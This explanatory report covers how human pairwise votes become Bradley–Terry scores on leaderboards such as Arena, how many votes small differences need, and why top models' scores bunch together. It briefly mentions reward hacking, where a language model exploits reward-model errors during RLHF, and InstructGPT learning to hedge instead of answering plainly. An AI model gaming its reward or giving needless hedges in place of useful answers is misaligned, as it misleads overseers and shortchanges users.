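# Whether human preference ratings can distinguish language models as their quality converges

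## How people's ratings of answers become a score for a model

A human preference rating records which of two answers a person liked better. Companies that build chat assistants collect many of these ratings to train their models and to learn which model is better, and public websites use such ratings to rank models. As models improve, their answers become more alike in everything a reader can easily see, so their scores get closer together and it becomes unclear what the remaining differences mean.

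In a pairwise comparison, a person sees a prompt and two answers, without the names of the models that wrote them, and picks one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows two answers to a prompt that defines serendipity as happy chance and asks for a sentence containing the word. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, gives a series of competing definitions and repeats the request after each, but never fulfills it. InstructGPT, a retrained version of GPT-3, restates the definition and then describes Lori, who moved to a new city and stumbled on a marketing job she loved. A person who picks the second answer gives InstructGPT one vote.

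Arena, the largest public site for such votes (earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena), uses the same procedure but lets anyone take part. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting until they prefer one model. The site shows the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking. The designers asked for comparisons instead of grades because thousands of strangers share no grading scale. One person may give an answer seven out of ten and another may give it five, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

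### Why laboratories collect votes

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. This gives it a great deal of knowledge and fluency but does not train it to do what a user asks. A pre-trained model may well continue a request with more requests, as GPT-3 did above.

Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers people. For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to produce similar ones. Writing answers is slow, and recognising a good one is easier, so the next stage relied on comparing answers.

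A reward model is trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs) and trained the reward model on the pairs from about 33,000 prompts. The model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a person would choose one over the other. The team dropped ties from the training data, so the reward model learned nothing directly from cases where contractors saw no difference.

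Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of post-training in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A penalty limits this by keeping the language model close to where it started.

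Laboratories then use the same kind of vote, on new prompts, to check whether the training worked. Tests with an answer key would be cheaper, but they don't cover most of what people ask for, such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which suit an answer key, made up about 18%.

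Training and evaluation now draw on some of the same votes. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site shares some of its users' feedback with developers, who use it to improve their models. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also ranked models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. This is efficient, but whatever voters habitually overlook is then missing from both the training target and the evaluation.

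### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952, turns a heap of votes into one number per model. It gives each model *m* a strength *s(m)* and derives every win probability from the difference of two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Ranking sites usually multiply the strengths by 400/ln 10, about 174, which puts them on the scale familiar from chess. The formula then reads:

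P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's score minus B's. An Arena score is a Bradley–Terry strength on this scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, explain. Smaller leads mean much less than the size of the numbers suggests. The table gives the expected share of decisive votes (those in which the rater picked a winner) and the preference margin, which is the distance of that share from one half.

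| Gap in points | Win rate of the higher model | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 0.014 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 0.071 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.140 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.260 |

When two models have similar scores, each point of lead adds about 0.14 percentage points to the leader's expected win rate. A model that leads by ten points would win about 514 of 1,000 decisive votes.

The formula describes each model with a single number. If that is enough, the odds of winning multiply along a chain of opponents. Win rates that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024 allow a rough check. GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its votes against an older GPT-4, which won 80% against the small open model Mistral 7B. Multiplying the odds (2.125 × 4 = 8.5) gives GPT-4 Turbo a predicted win rate of 89.5% against Mistral 7B. The observed rate was 90%, from 144 votes. The fit may be worse for other trios of models, particularly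 where one is strong at code and another at prose.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Arena's operators at one time fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 and scored the others relative to it, while *RSI Arena* (2026), a later project with the same kind of rating, sets the average of its own models at 1,000. A score of 1,300 on one list therefore has no meaning on another. If voters judged every model on a list to have improved by the same amount, no score would change.

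The basic formula handles only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, counts half of the ties as wins for each model. Suppose that of 100 votes, 45 go to model A, 30 go to model B and 25 are ties. Leaving out the ties gives A 60% of the votes and a lead of 70 points, while splitting them gives A 57.5% and a lead of 53 points. The difference between the two leads grows as ties become more common.

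Chess uses the Elo system, which updates both players' ratings after every game. If two models start at 1,400 and each vote can change a rating by at most 16 points, the winner of the first vote goes to 1,408 and the loser to 1,392. The final ratings then depend on the order of the votes. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 votes between two models and shuffled their order. When the better model had a 60% chance of winning each vote, the ratings were stable. When its chance was near 50%, the models repeatedly swapped places, and a single ordering could leave the worse model with the higher rating. Averaging over 100 or more shuffles largely fixed this. Language models do not get better or worse between votes as chess players do between games, so there is little reason to let order matter, and Arena's team replaced Elo with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes together.

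Arena's default ranking uses style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the effect of length and formatting from the estimate of a model's strength. A gap of 100 points in this ranking means that the higher-ranked model wins 64% of the time when the answers are similar in style. Its raw share of votes may differ.

### What a confidence interval covers

Every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so ranking sites publish an interval around it, usually a 95% confidence interval. If a site gathered its votes many times, each time with new prompts and visitors from the same crowd, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes from that crowd would produce. The interval accounts for chance differences in which prompts and visitors are sampled, and it narrows as votes accumulate. Chiang and colleagues used a method for computing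 it that remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry formula does not fit the votes exactly.

The intervals around scores also make ranks uncertain, so Arena now reports a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If model M scores 1,500 with an interval from 1,494 to 1,506, and model N scores 1,508 with an interval from 1,503 to 1,513, N has the higher position. But their intervals overlap, so M might still be stronger, and the site treats the two as tied.

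These intervals don't account for errors that voters share. If most visitors favour confident answers regardless of their accuracy, more votes will narrow the interval around a score that still includes this bias. Even when the intervals are narrow, the order of models can depend on a few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a few carefully chosen votes can reorder the top of a list. This doesn't contradict the intervals, which describe chance variation rather than deliberate deletion, but it shows how close neighbouring models at the top may be.

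### Three questions behind one vote

A win rate near 50% can mean that two models give similar answers, that raters can't perceive the difference, or that raters' choices don't reflect the quality that matters, so it doesn't prove that the models are equally good.

If a rater asks two models for the boiling point of water at sea level in degrees Celsius, both will answer 100. A rater who must choose between these identical answers has to pick at random, however carefully they read them.

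If two models are asked for ten films from the 1930s set in France, one might give a correct list while the other includes a film from 1946. That error matters for many purposes, but a rater who doesn't know the dates and doesn't look them up sees two equally good lists. The error lies outside visible quality, which is the part of an answer's quality that a rater can perceive with the time and knowledge available.

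A rater can see a clear difference between two answers and still choose the less useful one. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, followed by a list of the factors involved. A rater who has learned to value caution may prefer this to an answer that plainly says the pumpkin will burst, though the plain answer is more useful. The researchers had told contractors to reward modesty about what one knows, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to reward hedging as a result.

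The people who run an evaluation partly decide which qualities matter most. The same team told contractors to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same two answers could get opposite votes under the two instructions.

### Two ways for quality to converge

The claim that language models are converging in quality can mean two things. The models may have become equally capable, in which case their similar scores are accurate. Or their abilities may still differ in ways that raters can no longer see in the answers, which would also produce similar scores.

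An example with invented numbers shows how large the second effect can be. In it, model B answers correctly and model A wrongly on 20% of prompts, and they are equally good on the rest. If raters notice every error, B wins all of that 20% and half of the remaining 80%, giving it 60% of votes and a lead of 70 points. If raters of the same two models notice only one error in four, B wins 5% of comparisons on merit and half of the other 95%, so its win rate drops to 52.5% and its lead to 17 points.

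A lead of 17 points could come from a slight advantage that everyone notices or a substantial one that most people miss, and telling these apart requires evidence beyond the votes. One way to get it is to give raters more time, more expertise or a way to check the answers. This should widen the gap if raters were missing errors and leave it about the same if they were not.

### When ratings separated models easily

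None of this caused much trouble when InstructGPT was developed. Ouyang and colleagues built it in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the numbers in a network that training adjusts). About 40 contractors compared its answers with GPT-3's on prompts from customers whose data wasn't used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (95% interval, ±3 percentage points). When the researchers placed a few worked examples before GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT still won 71% (±4 points). On the chess-like scale, these are leads of roughly 300 and 155 points.

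Contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, whose larger size did not make up for its lack of post-training. The evidence is a chart of how often each model beat a common opponent, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned only on human demonstrations.

The researchers compared the models on prompts that customers had written for InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results changed little when they repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the preference did not come only from pleasing the people who supplied the data. Individual contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but a preference of 85% is large enough to detect despite that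 much disagreement.

Even so, the contractors were judging whether a model did what the prompt asked, not its general ability. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of which continuation of a passage makes sense, the small InstructGPT model scored 55.2% without worked examples, against 78.1% for the large GPT-3. On DROP, a reading test that requires some counting and arithmetic, it scored 14.7 against 27.5. The large model's greater ability did little for its ratings when it failed to do what the prompt asked, a failure that anyone could see and that customers cared about.

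More recent comparisons can show much smaller gaps between models. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) collected people's votes on marketing ideas generated by a range of models, including OpenAI's o3 and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came last. According to its Bradley–Terry fit, people would prefer the top model to the bottom one in only about 61% of comparisons. That is a gap of about 78 points, roughly a quarter of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which was fine-tuned from it. Raters' tastes in marketing ideas differ, which would narrow the range even if the models differed greatly in quality.

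## Statistical theory: how many votes a small difference needs

Halving a preference's margin over 50% quadruples the votes needed to detect it. An 85% preference, like the one for InstructGPT over GPT-3, shows up clearly in about twenty votes. The 61% preference for the best model over the worst in *Creativity Benchmark* takes a little over 200. Near the top of a current leaderboard, where neighbouring models can be only a few points apart, detecting a difference can take tens of thousands of votes.

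### The formula and three cases

Suppose voters have no preference between two models, so each decisive vote is like the toss of a fair coin. After n decisive votes, one model's share will usually differ slightly from one half. The typical size of this deviation, called the standard error, is 1/(2√n), or 5 percentage points after 100 votes and half a point after 10,000.

A researcher looking for a real difference has to limit two kinds of mistake. The first is a false alarm. At the customary 5% level, the researcher declares a difference only if the share lies more than 1.96 standard errors from one half, which happens 5% of the time with a fair coin. The second is a miss. The chance of detecting a difference that exists is the test's power, and 90% is a common target. An estimate falls more than 1.28 standard errors below the true value only 10% of the time, so the true margin δ has to lie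 1.28 standard errors beyond the threshold:

δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 1/(2√n)

Solving for n gives the number of decisive votes:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

where z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 1.28. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applies this formula to a model that wins 56% of its votes against a rival. The margin is 0.06 and the answer is about 731 votes. With that many, the researcher declares a difference if the share exceeds 53.6%, and a model with a true win rate of 56% passes this mark nine times in ten. The table adds two smaller gaps, of a size that now separates leading models on Arena.

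| Win rate | Gap in points | Preference margin | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 42 | 0.060 | 731 |
| 53.7% | 26 | 0.037 | about 1,900 |
| 50.6% | 4 | 0.0058 | about 79,000 |

For gaps below about 100 points, a shortcut is to divide 1.27 million by the square of the gap.

A thousand votes are far too few to reliably distinguish two models that are four points apart. With that many votes, a test finds a significant difference only about 6.5% of the time, barely more often than if the models were equal. In about 15% of those findings, the weaker model appears to win.

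The formula gives the number of decisive votes needed, so ties raise the total. In the closest Arena pairs that Lee examined, voters typically called a tie about 21% of the time. At that rate, collecting 79,000 decisive votes would take about 100,000 total votes.

To plan a study, a researcher needs a rough estimate of the margin, and Lee recommends getting one from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. A pilot of that size can identify an easy comparison but is too small to plan a hard one. If one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the true margin could be zero or large enough to detect with a few dozen votes.

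A better test would still follow the inverse-square rule. Lee uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much evidence each vote provides against the hypothesis of no preference. For small margins, this is about 2δ² per vote. Lee proves that every test needs a certain total amount of this evidence to keep its errors low. The proof establishes the dependence on δ² but not the constant, and the 2.63 comes from the ordinary test above.

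### What shared opponents add

The numbers in the table are for votes that compare the two models directly. On a leaderboard, most of a model's votes come from comparisons with other models, which also help distinguish the two. If A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, that is some evidence that A is stronger than B, even if no one has compared A with B.

In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) work out how accurate such estimates are by treating the leaderboard as an electrical circuit. Each model is a junction, and the votes between two models form a wire that conducts better the more votes there are. The error in the estimated gap between two models depends on the effective resistance between them, the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole network. One part of their limit on the error grows with the square root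 of this resistance, and another shrinks as the whole network becomes better connected.

The usual rules for circuits show how large the gain can be. Suppose that A and B have 1,000 votes against each other and each has 1,000 votes against C. The direct wire between A and B has a conductance of 1,000. The route through C has a conductance of 500, because it is two such wires end to end. The conductances of parallel routes add, so the comparison is as precise as 1,500 head-to-head votes would make it. The 2,000 votes against C therefore add as much precision as 500 direct votes, or a quarter of a direct vote each.

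With twenty shared opponents instead of one, the total rises to 11,000 votes, which is enough to detect a gap of about 11 points but far too few to detect a gap of 4. The calculation also assumes that the models are similar in strength. A vote against an opponent that the model beats 90% of the time provides only about a third as much information as a vote between evenly matched models, because the result is largely predictable.

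Shared opponents therefore do not in themselves reduce the number of votes a comparison needs, but they let a site reuse votes that it collected for other purposes. If A and B met only other models, each would need about 158,000 votes before a test could reliably detect a four-point gap between them. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page from April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed and typically has more. Even against evenly matched opponents with precisely known scores, 1,000 votes would give a model's score a 95% interval of about ±22 points.

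A site can also direct votes to where they help most. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule for Arena that favours pairs where one more vote would most reduce uncertainty. Arena's 2026 policy usually gives public models equal chances of selection, with more votes for new and leading models. The score calculation reweights the votes so that this unequal sampling does not distort the ranking.

Indirect evidence is only as reliable as the assumption that one number can describe each model, and it lets votes involving other models decide a near-tie. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 early Arena votes for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader, and found that two votes were enough. In both, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. The Bradley–Terry fit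 adjusts a score roughly in proportion to how unexpected each result is, so a loss to a very weak opponent lowers a model's score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal one.

### Prompts that differ in how much they reveal

Two models may give equally good answers to most prompts and differ only on some, such as hard programming questions. How these differences are distributed across prompts determines whether there is a better way to allocate votes than spreading them over everything users ask.

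Suppose users send ten equally common types of prompt, and one model has a margin of 0.06 on each. A vote on any type then provides the same evidence, so the researcher needs 731 votes however they are divided among the types. If the model instead has a margin of 0.30 on one type and none on the other nine, its overall margin is 0.03, and detecting it with ordinary sampling takes about 2,900 votes. A researcher who knew which type to examine would need only about 30.

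The researcher usually doesn't know this in advance. Lee proves that, in the worst case, no allocation beats giving each type votes in proportion to its frequency by more than a constant factor. The proof uses an adversary who sees the allocation and hides the difference in whichever type has the fewest votes relative to its frequency. Under proportional allocation, no type has fewer votes relative to its frequency than any other.

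A two-stage procedure can do better if the differences are concentrated in a few types of prompt. The researcher first collects a few votes on every type, then spends the remaining votes on the types with the largest apparent margins. In Lee's simulations, this increased power when a few types accounted for most of the difference, but reduced it when the difference was the same across types, because the first stage used up votes without finding types worth focusing on. The procedure gave no average improvement when replayed on real Arena votes grouped into broad types such as language. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions with several votes on each, average power rose only from 6.7% to 8.1%. Lee also found larger margins between models on MT-Bench than on Arena, so choosing suitable prompts may help more than changing how votes are divided among them.

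The theorem concerns whether any difference exists, but an overall ranking can miss some differences. If A wins 60% of votes on code and B wins 60% on an equal number of writing prompts, the models clearly differ. But each wins half of the votes overall, so a ranking that ignores the type of prompt would not separate them, no matter how many votes were collected.

### How many pairs were close

Lee examined 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 decisive Arena votes, to find out how common small margins are. Six pairs (17.6%) had a margin of at most 0.10. Detecting a margin of 0.10 takes 263 votes, and detecting the median margin among the six, 0.072, takes about 506. Most of the other pairs were easy to separate. The median margin over all 34 was 0.321, a gap of about 265 points, which takes 26 votes to detect.

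Six pairs are too few to estimate the share precisely. Even if the 34 were a random sample of all pairs, the 95% interval would run from about 8% to 34%. Lee cites a 2023 paper for the votes, and Arena opened in April of that year, so they probably come from its first months, when the list mixed GPT-4 with small open models.

It is also unclear which way the selection of pairs distorts the result. Lee suggests that clear contests attracted more votes, which would make close pairs look rarer than they were. But Chiang and colleagues report that Arena deliberately gave more votes to models of similar performance, which would have the opposite effect. On BigCodeArena, a site where people can run two models' code before choosing between them, Lee found that 27 of 66 pairs (41%) had a margin of at most 0.10. That count includes pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, for which the standard error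 is 16 percentage points, so many of them may be on the wrong side of the 0.10 cutoff.

The 17.6% is therefore weak evidence about today's models. The formula is a better guide because it applies to any pair whose margin is known.

### Careless votes and shared bias

Some visitors click without reading. If a share q of decisive votes is random, those votes split evenly between the two models, and the margin shrinks from δ to (1 − q)δ. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − q)². With q = 0.3 the factor is 2.04, so a 56% win rate appears as 54.2% and detecting it takes about 1,490 votes instead of 731. With q = 0.5 the factor is 4.

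Raters who overlook errors have the same effect. If they notice only one error in four, as in the earlier example, the margin falls to a quarter of its size and the votes needed rise sixteenfold, from 263 to about 4,200.

Random votes shrink every gap between models but favour none of them, so with enough data the models would still end up in the right order. With limited data, they can change places. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and followed three models. One fell from 36th to 41st, another rose from 39th to 34th, and the third stayed at 21st. Together, the three appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so their scores rested on relatively few votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal know of no study that could be used to estimate the real share of careless voters. Random votes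 are also hard to filter out because they look just like honest votes from people with unusual taste.

Votes skewed in the same direction are a different problem. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of the votes to a chosen model, as a dishonest developer might, each of the three models they tested rose at least four places. A taste that most voters share also skews votes in one direction, even when nobody cheats.

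Suppose that voters who checked every fact would give model A 52% of their votes, but most voters like model B's confident tone, which shifts three percentage points to B, so B wins with 51%. After about 26,000 votes, B's lead has a 90% chance of being statistically significant. After a million, the 95% confidence interval for B's win rate runs from 50.9% to 51.1%. That interval accurately measures what these voters prefer, but voters who checked every fact would still favour A.

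Even a very slight tendency for votes to err together limits how small a difference they can detect. Lee calculates that detecting a margin of 0.05 takes 1,051 independent votes. If every pair of votes had a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes would be enough, because together they could never be worth more than 1,000 independent ones. Lee found almost no correlation in the Arena data, but only checked votes on the same prompt. More than 99.9% of prompts had just one vote for a given pair of models, so the check could not have revealed a taste that voters share across prompts.

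### Why "no difference detected" does not mean "equal"

If one model wins 53% of 200 votes, the result is not significant. The 95% interval runs from 46% to 60%, so the models could be equal or the winner could lead by up to about 70 Elo points, and 200 votes are too few to tell which. Likewise, two models whose rank ranges overlap on Arena may be equal or may have too few votes to separate them.

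To show that two models, A and B, are practically equal, a researcher has to reverse the usual test by assuming that they differ by at least some amount m and checking whether the data rule this out. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to reject a lead of m or more for A and one to reject the same lead for B. Both tests reject at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for A's lead over B lies entirely between −m and +m.

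The number of votes follows much as before. Both tests succeed if the estimated margin is at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit. If the models are truly equal, the estimate falls within 1.645 standard errors of zero 90% of the time. So m has to be 3.29 standard errors, which gives

n ≈ 2.71/m²

If two models are equally preferred, showing that the win rate lies between 48% and 52% takes about 6,800 decisive votes, and showing that it lies between 49% and 51% takes about 27,000. If one model is slightly preferred, it takes more votes, and the number grows without limit as the true win rate approaches either end of the range.

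Researchers who claim equality seldom meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, whose parameters take up less memory, performs as well as the original, and found that none stated a numerical limit in advance. These claims rest on accuracy scores rather than votes, but the same standard applies.

Singh also shows that two models can have similar average scores but disagree on many problems. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, yet on 17.7% of the problems one was right and the other wrong. Singh estimates that showing equality within two points would take 2,730 problems. That figure accounts for the chance of failing only one of the two tests required, and an 80% chance of passing both would require about 3,800 problems.

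The hardest choice is m. As *Conditional equivalence testing* explains, a wide limit makes the claim of equality meaningless and a narrow one makes it almost impossible to establish, so ideally the limit should be smaller than the smallest difference that matters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set the limit at five percentage points when testing eight top-scoring models for equality, because the next group was 30 to 48 points behind. With a wide limit, two results can differ significantly and still count as practically equal. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed ten percentage points between a model's scores in the two languages. Four models showed a significant difference, but their scores counted as equivalent because the difference was never more than 4.8 points.

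For chat models, a sensible equivalence limit depends on how the models differ. A person choosing an assistant for everyday writing may not care whether it wins 50% or 51% of votes. But suppose two models are equally good except that one gives dangerous medical advice on 1% of prompts, and every rater notices. The safer model wins 50.5% of votes. Detecting that lead takes about 105,000 votes, but after 10,000 the two models would most likely pass an equivalence test with limits of 48% and 52%.

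## Public leaderboards: how close the top models now stand

In 2023, OpenAI's best model led Google's best by 205 points on Arena's text board, enough to win 76% of decisive votes between them. In late November 2026, the top model led the tenth by 26 points, enough to win 53.7%. Most of the narrowing had happened by March 2026, and the top scores have spread out a little since then.

### The scores from 2023 to November 2026

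The longest series of scores comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which tracks each company's best model using Arena's historical scores with style control switched on. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. The gap between the top four was therefore 22 points, down from about 97 in the previous year's edition.

Alibaba's best model scored 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424, which puts them 54 and 79 points behind Anthropic's and outside this cluster. A model with a 79-point lead wins 61% of votes. Some retellings still put six companies in the cluster. The United Nations University (UNU) adds Alibaba and DeepSeek, probably because the survey's summary lists all six right after the figure of 25 points.

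| Date | Models compared | Gap in points | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Best of OpenAI and best of Google | 205 | 76% |
| AI Index 2025 | First and fourth | about 97 | 64% |
| March 2026 | Best of the first and fourth companies | 22 | 53% |
| November 2026 | Best of the first and fourth companies | 34 to 39 | 55% to 56% |

The last row is an estimate from the leaderboard that Arena (2026) dated 22 November. The top fifteen models all came from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and the fifteenth scored 1,493. The Chinese company Moonshot had a model at 1,488, so the fourth-ranked company's best model scored between 1,488 and 1,493.

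The AI Index also gives gaps as percentages, such as 2.7% for the 39 points between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. These percentages have no clear meaning because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the 39-point gap would become 1.6%, but the American model would still win 56% of votes between the two.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) republishes Arena's leaderboards every week. In its text table for the week to 29 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 ±10, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501 ±4, and the thirtieth model had 1,482. Six of the top ten were Claude models and three were Gemini models, so some of the close scores are between models from the same family.

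By Arena's rule for overlapping intervals, the first four models could each be the best. The tenth could rank as high as fourth.

Twelve weeks earlier, the top ten were even closer together. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for the week to 6 September listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first at 1,507 and a Meta model tenth at 1,492. Three Gemini 4 models and Meta's Muse Wonder then entered above all of them, widening the gap from 15 points to 26. The new leader's score is uncertain by ten points, so the size of this change is uncertain too. Still, second-placed Gemini 4 Argon, at 1,520 ±5, scored clearly higher than any model on the September board.

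The best score has also risen more slowly lately. It rose 98 points in thirteen months, from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, and then 24 points in the next eight months. The scale seems to have held steady. Claude Opus 4.6, which led in March, scored 1,503 that month, 1,505 in September and 1,503 in November.

### Newer models that voters like no better

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In November, Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 ±3 and Opus 5.5 scored 1,507 ±6. A four-point lead means the newer model would win 50.6% of decisive votes against the older one. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +11 points, or 49.6% to 51.5% of decisive votes.

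The 90% interval lies entirely between win rates of 48% and 52%. By the equivalence test with those limits, Arena's voters like the two models equally well, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference.

Three models that Anthropic released between these two did no better. Opus 4.7 scored 1,501 and Opus 4.8 scored 1,482 in November. Opus 5, released in July, scored 1,493 ±5 in September, when Opus 4.6 scored 1,505 ±4. These intervals don't overlap, so voters preferred the older model, though only by about 52% to 48%.

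Capability tests rank the same models in a different order. Epoch AI's *Models* ranks models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It gives 162 to Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July. The tenth-placed model scores 158, and no model released in February is in the top ten, so Opus 4.6, which came out that month, can score at most 158.

Votes can also separate the generations on front-end coding. On Arena's board for this task, each model builds a web page or small application and the visitor compares the results. Opus 5.5, at its highest effort setting, scored 1,820 in November. Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten in September, when tenth place stood at 1,625. If Arena still listed Opus 4.6 then, the gap is about 195 points or more, and voters would choose the newer model's work at least three times in four.

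OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has an even more uneven record. It leads Epoch AI's index at 166, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ranked it joint first with Claude Fable 5.1 on both of its main indices. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But on the front-end coding board, it entered in first place at 1,797 ±24 and then fell to sixth at 1,764 ±8 as more votes came in and newer models were added.

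According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Astra joined the text board on 11 September. Ten weeks later it was not in the top fifteen, so its score was at most 1,493 and it would lose at least 55% of votes to Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which costs about a thirteenth as much per word, scored 1,498. Someone choosing a model for mathematics or programming by its rank on the text board could easily choose badly.

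### Why the text scores bunch together

The top models may score so closely because visitors mostly ask easy questions, which every leading model answers well. Arena's separate rankings for different kinds of prompt allow a partial test of this. About 4.5 million of the 9.2 million votes on the text board are on prompts that Arena (2026) classes as hard. If easy prompts were narrowing the leader's margin, it should lead by more on the hard ones. Its lead over second place was 2 points on hard prompts, against 7 points overall. On prompts about software and IT, the lead was 1 point.

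In the September results for coding prompts on the text board, scores were close well beyond second place. The first model scored 1,552 and the thirtieth 1,520, a gap of 32 points, so the thirtieth would win about 45% of its votes against the first. Easy questions therefore can't be the main reason the scores are so close. Even when Arena classes a prompt as hard, the top models may answer it equally well, or their answers may have faults the voter can't see.

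Careless voting doesn't fully explain the small gaps either, because the front-end board had much larger ones in the same week in November, as the table shows. The two boards' scores have different zero points, so the comparison has to use win rates.

| Rank | Text score | First model's win rate | Front-end coding score | First model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,527 | | 1,822 | |
| 2 | 1,520 | 51.0% | 1,820 | 50.3% |
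| 5 | 1,507 | 52.9% | 1,765 | 58.1% |
| 10 | 1,501 | 53.7% | 1,745 | 60.9% |
| 30 | 1,482 | 56.4% | 1,637 | 74.4% |

Random clicks alone cannot explain why the gap between first and tenth is smaller on the text board than on the front-end board. About two thirds of the votes would have to be random to shrink the top model's win rate against the tenth from 60.9% to 53.7%. No model could then win more than about 67% of its votes against any opponent, however weak. Yet in September, Arena's ratings on the text board ran from 1,506 down to 1,274, a gap that implies a win rate of 79%. Voters on the text board can still tell a strong model from a weak one and have trouble only near the top.

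The mix of votes changed in 2026. Since March, Arena has turned 10% of the sessions in which people chat with a single model into blind comparisons, and since May it has counted those votes. They involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. They also introduced two biases: voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit to estimate its effect and remove it from the scores. The new votes may have shifted individual models' scores, but they can't have caused the bunching, because four companies were already within 22 points in March, before Arena counted these votes.

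The AI Index used scores with style control for its whole series, so switching it on can't have caused the gap to fall from 205 points in 2023 to 22 in March 2026. Style control might still make every gap somewhat smaller than the raw votes would. If stronger models also format their answers better, removing the effect of formatting could remove some of their advantage.

Either the leading models are about equally good at what people ask them in a chat, or they differ in ways that voters can't see. The coding results fit the second explanation. A visitor to the text board who asks for a program sees two blocks of code and may not notice that one fails on an empty input. On the front-end board, a visitor can tell at the first click that a calendar doesn't open. In the week to 6 September, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 10 points behind the leader on the text board's coding prompts and 123 points behind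 on the front-end board. Those gaps correspond to win rates of 51% and 67% for the leader over Kimi K3, though a different model led each board.

The same results also fit the first explanation, because the tasks differ. Building a whole application takes many steps, and a small advantage on each could add up to a large one. A request to fix ten lines of code may leave little room to do better. Companies may also have put more effort into training models for long programming jobs than for conversation, so chat quality could have levelled off while coding improved. That would explain why Opus 5 beat Opus 4.6 at coding but lost to it in chat.

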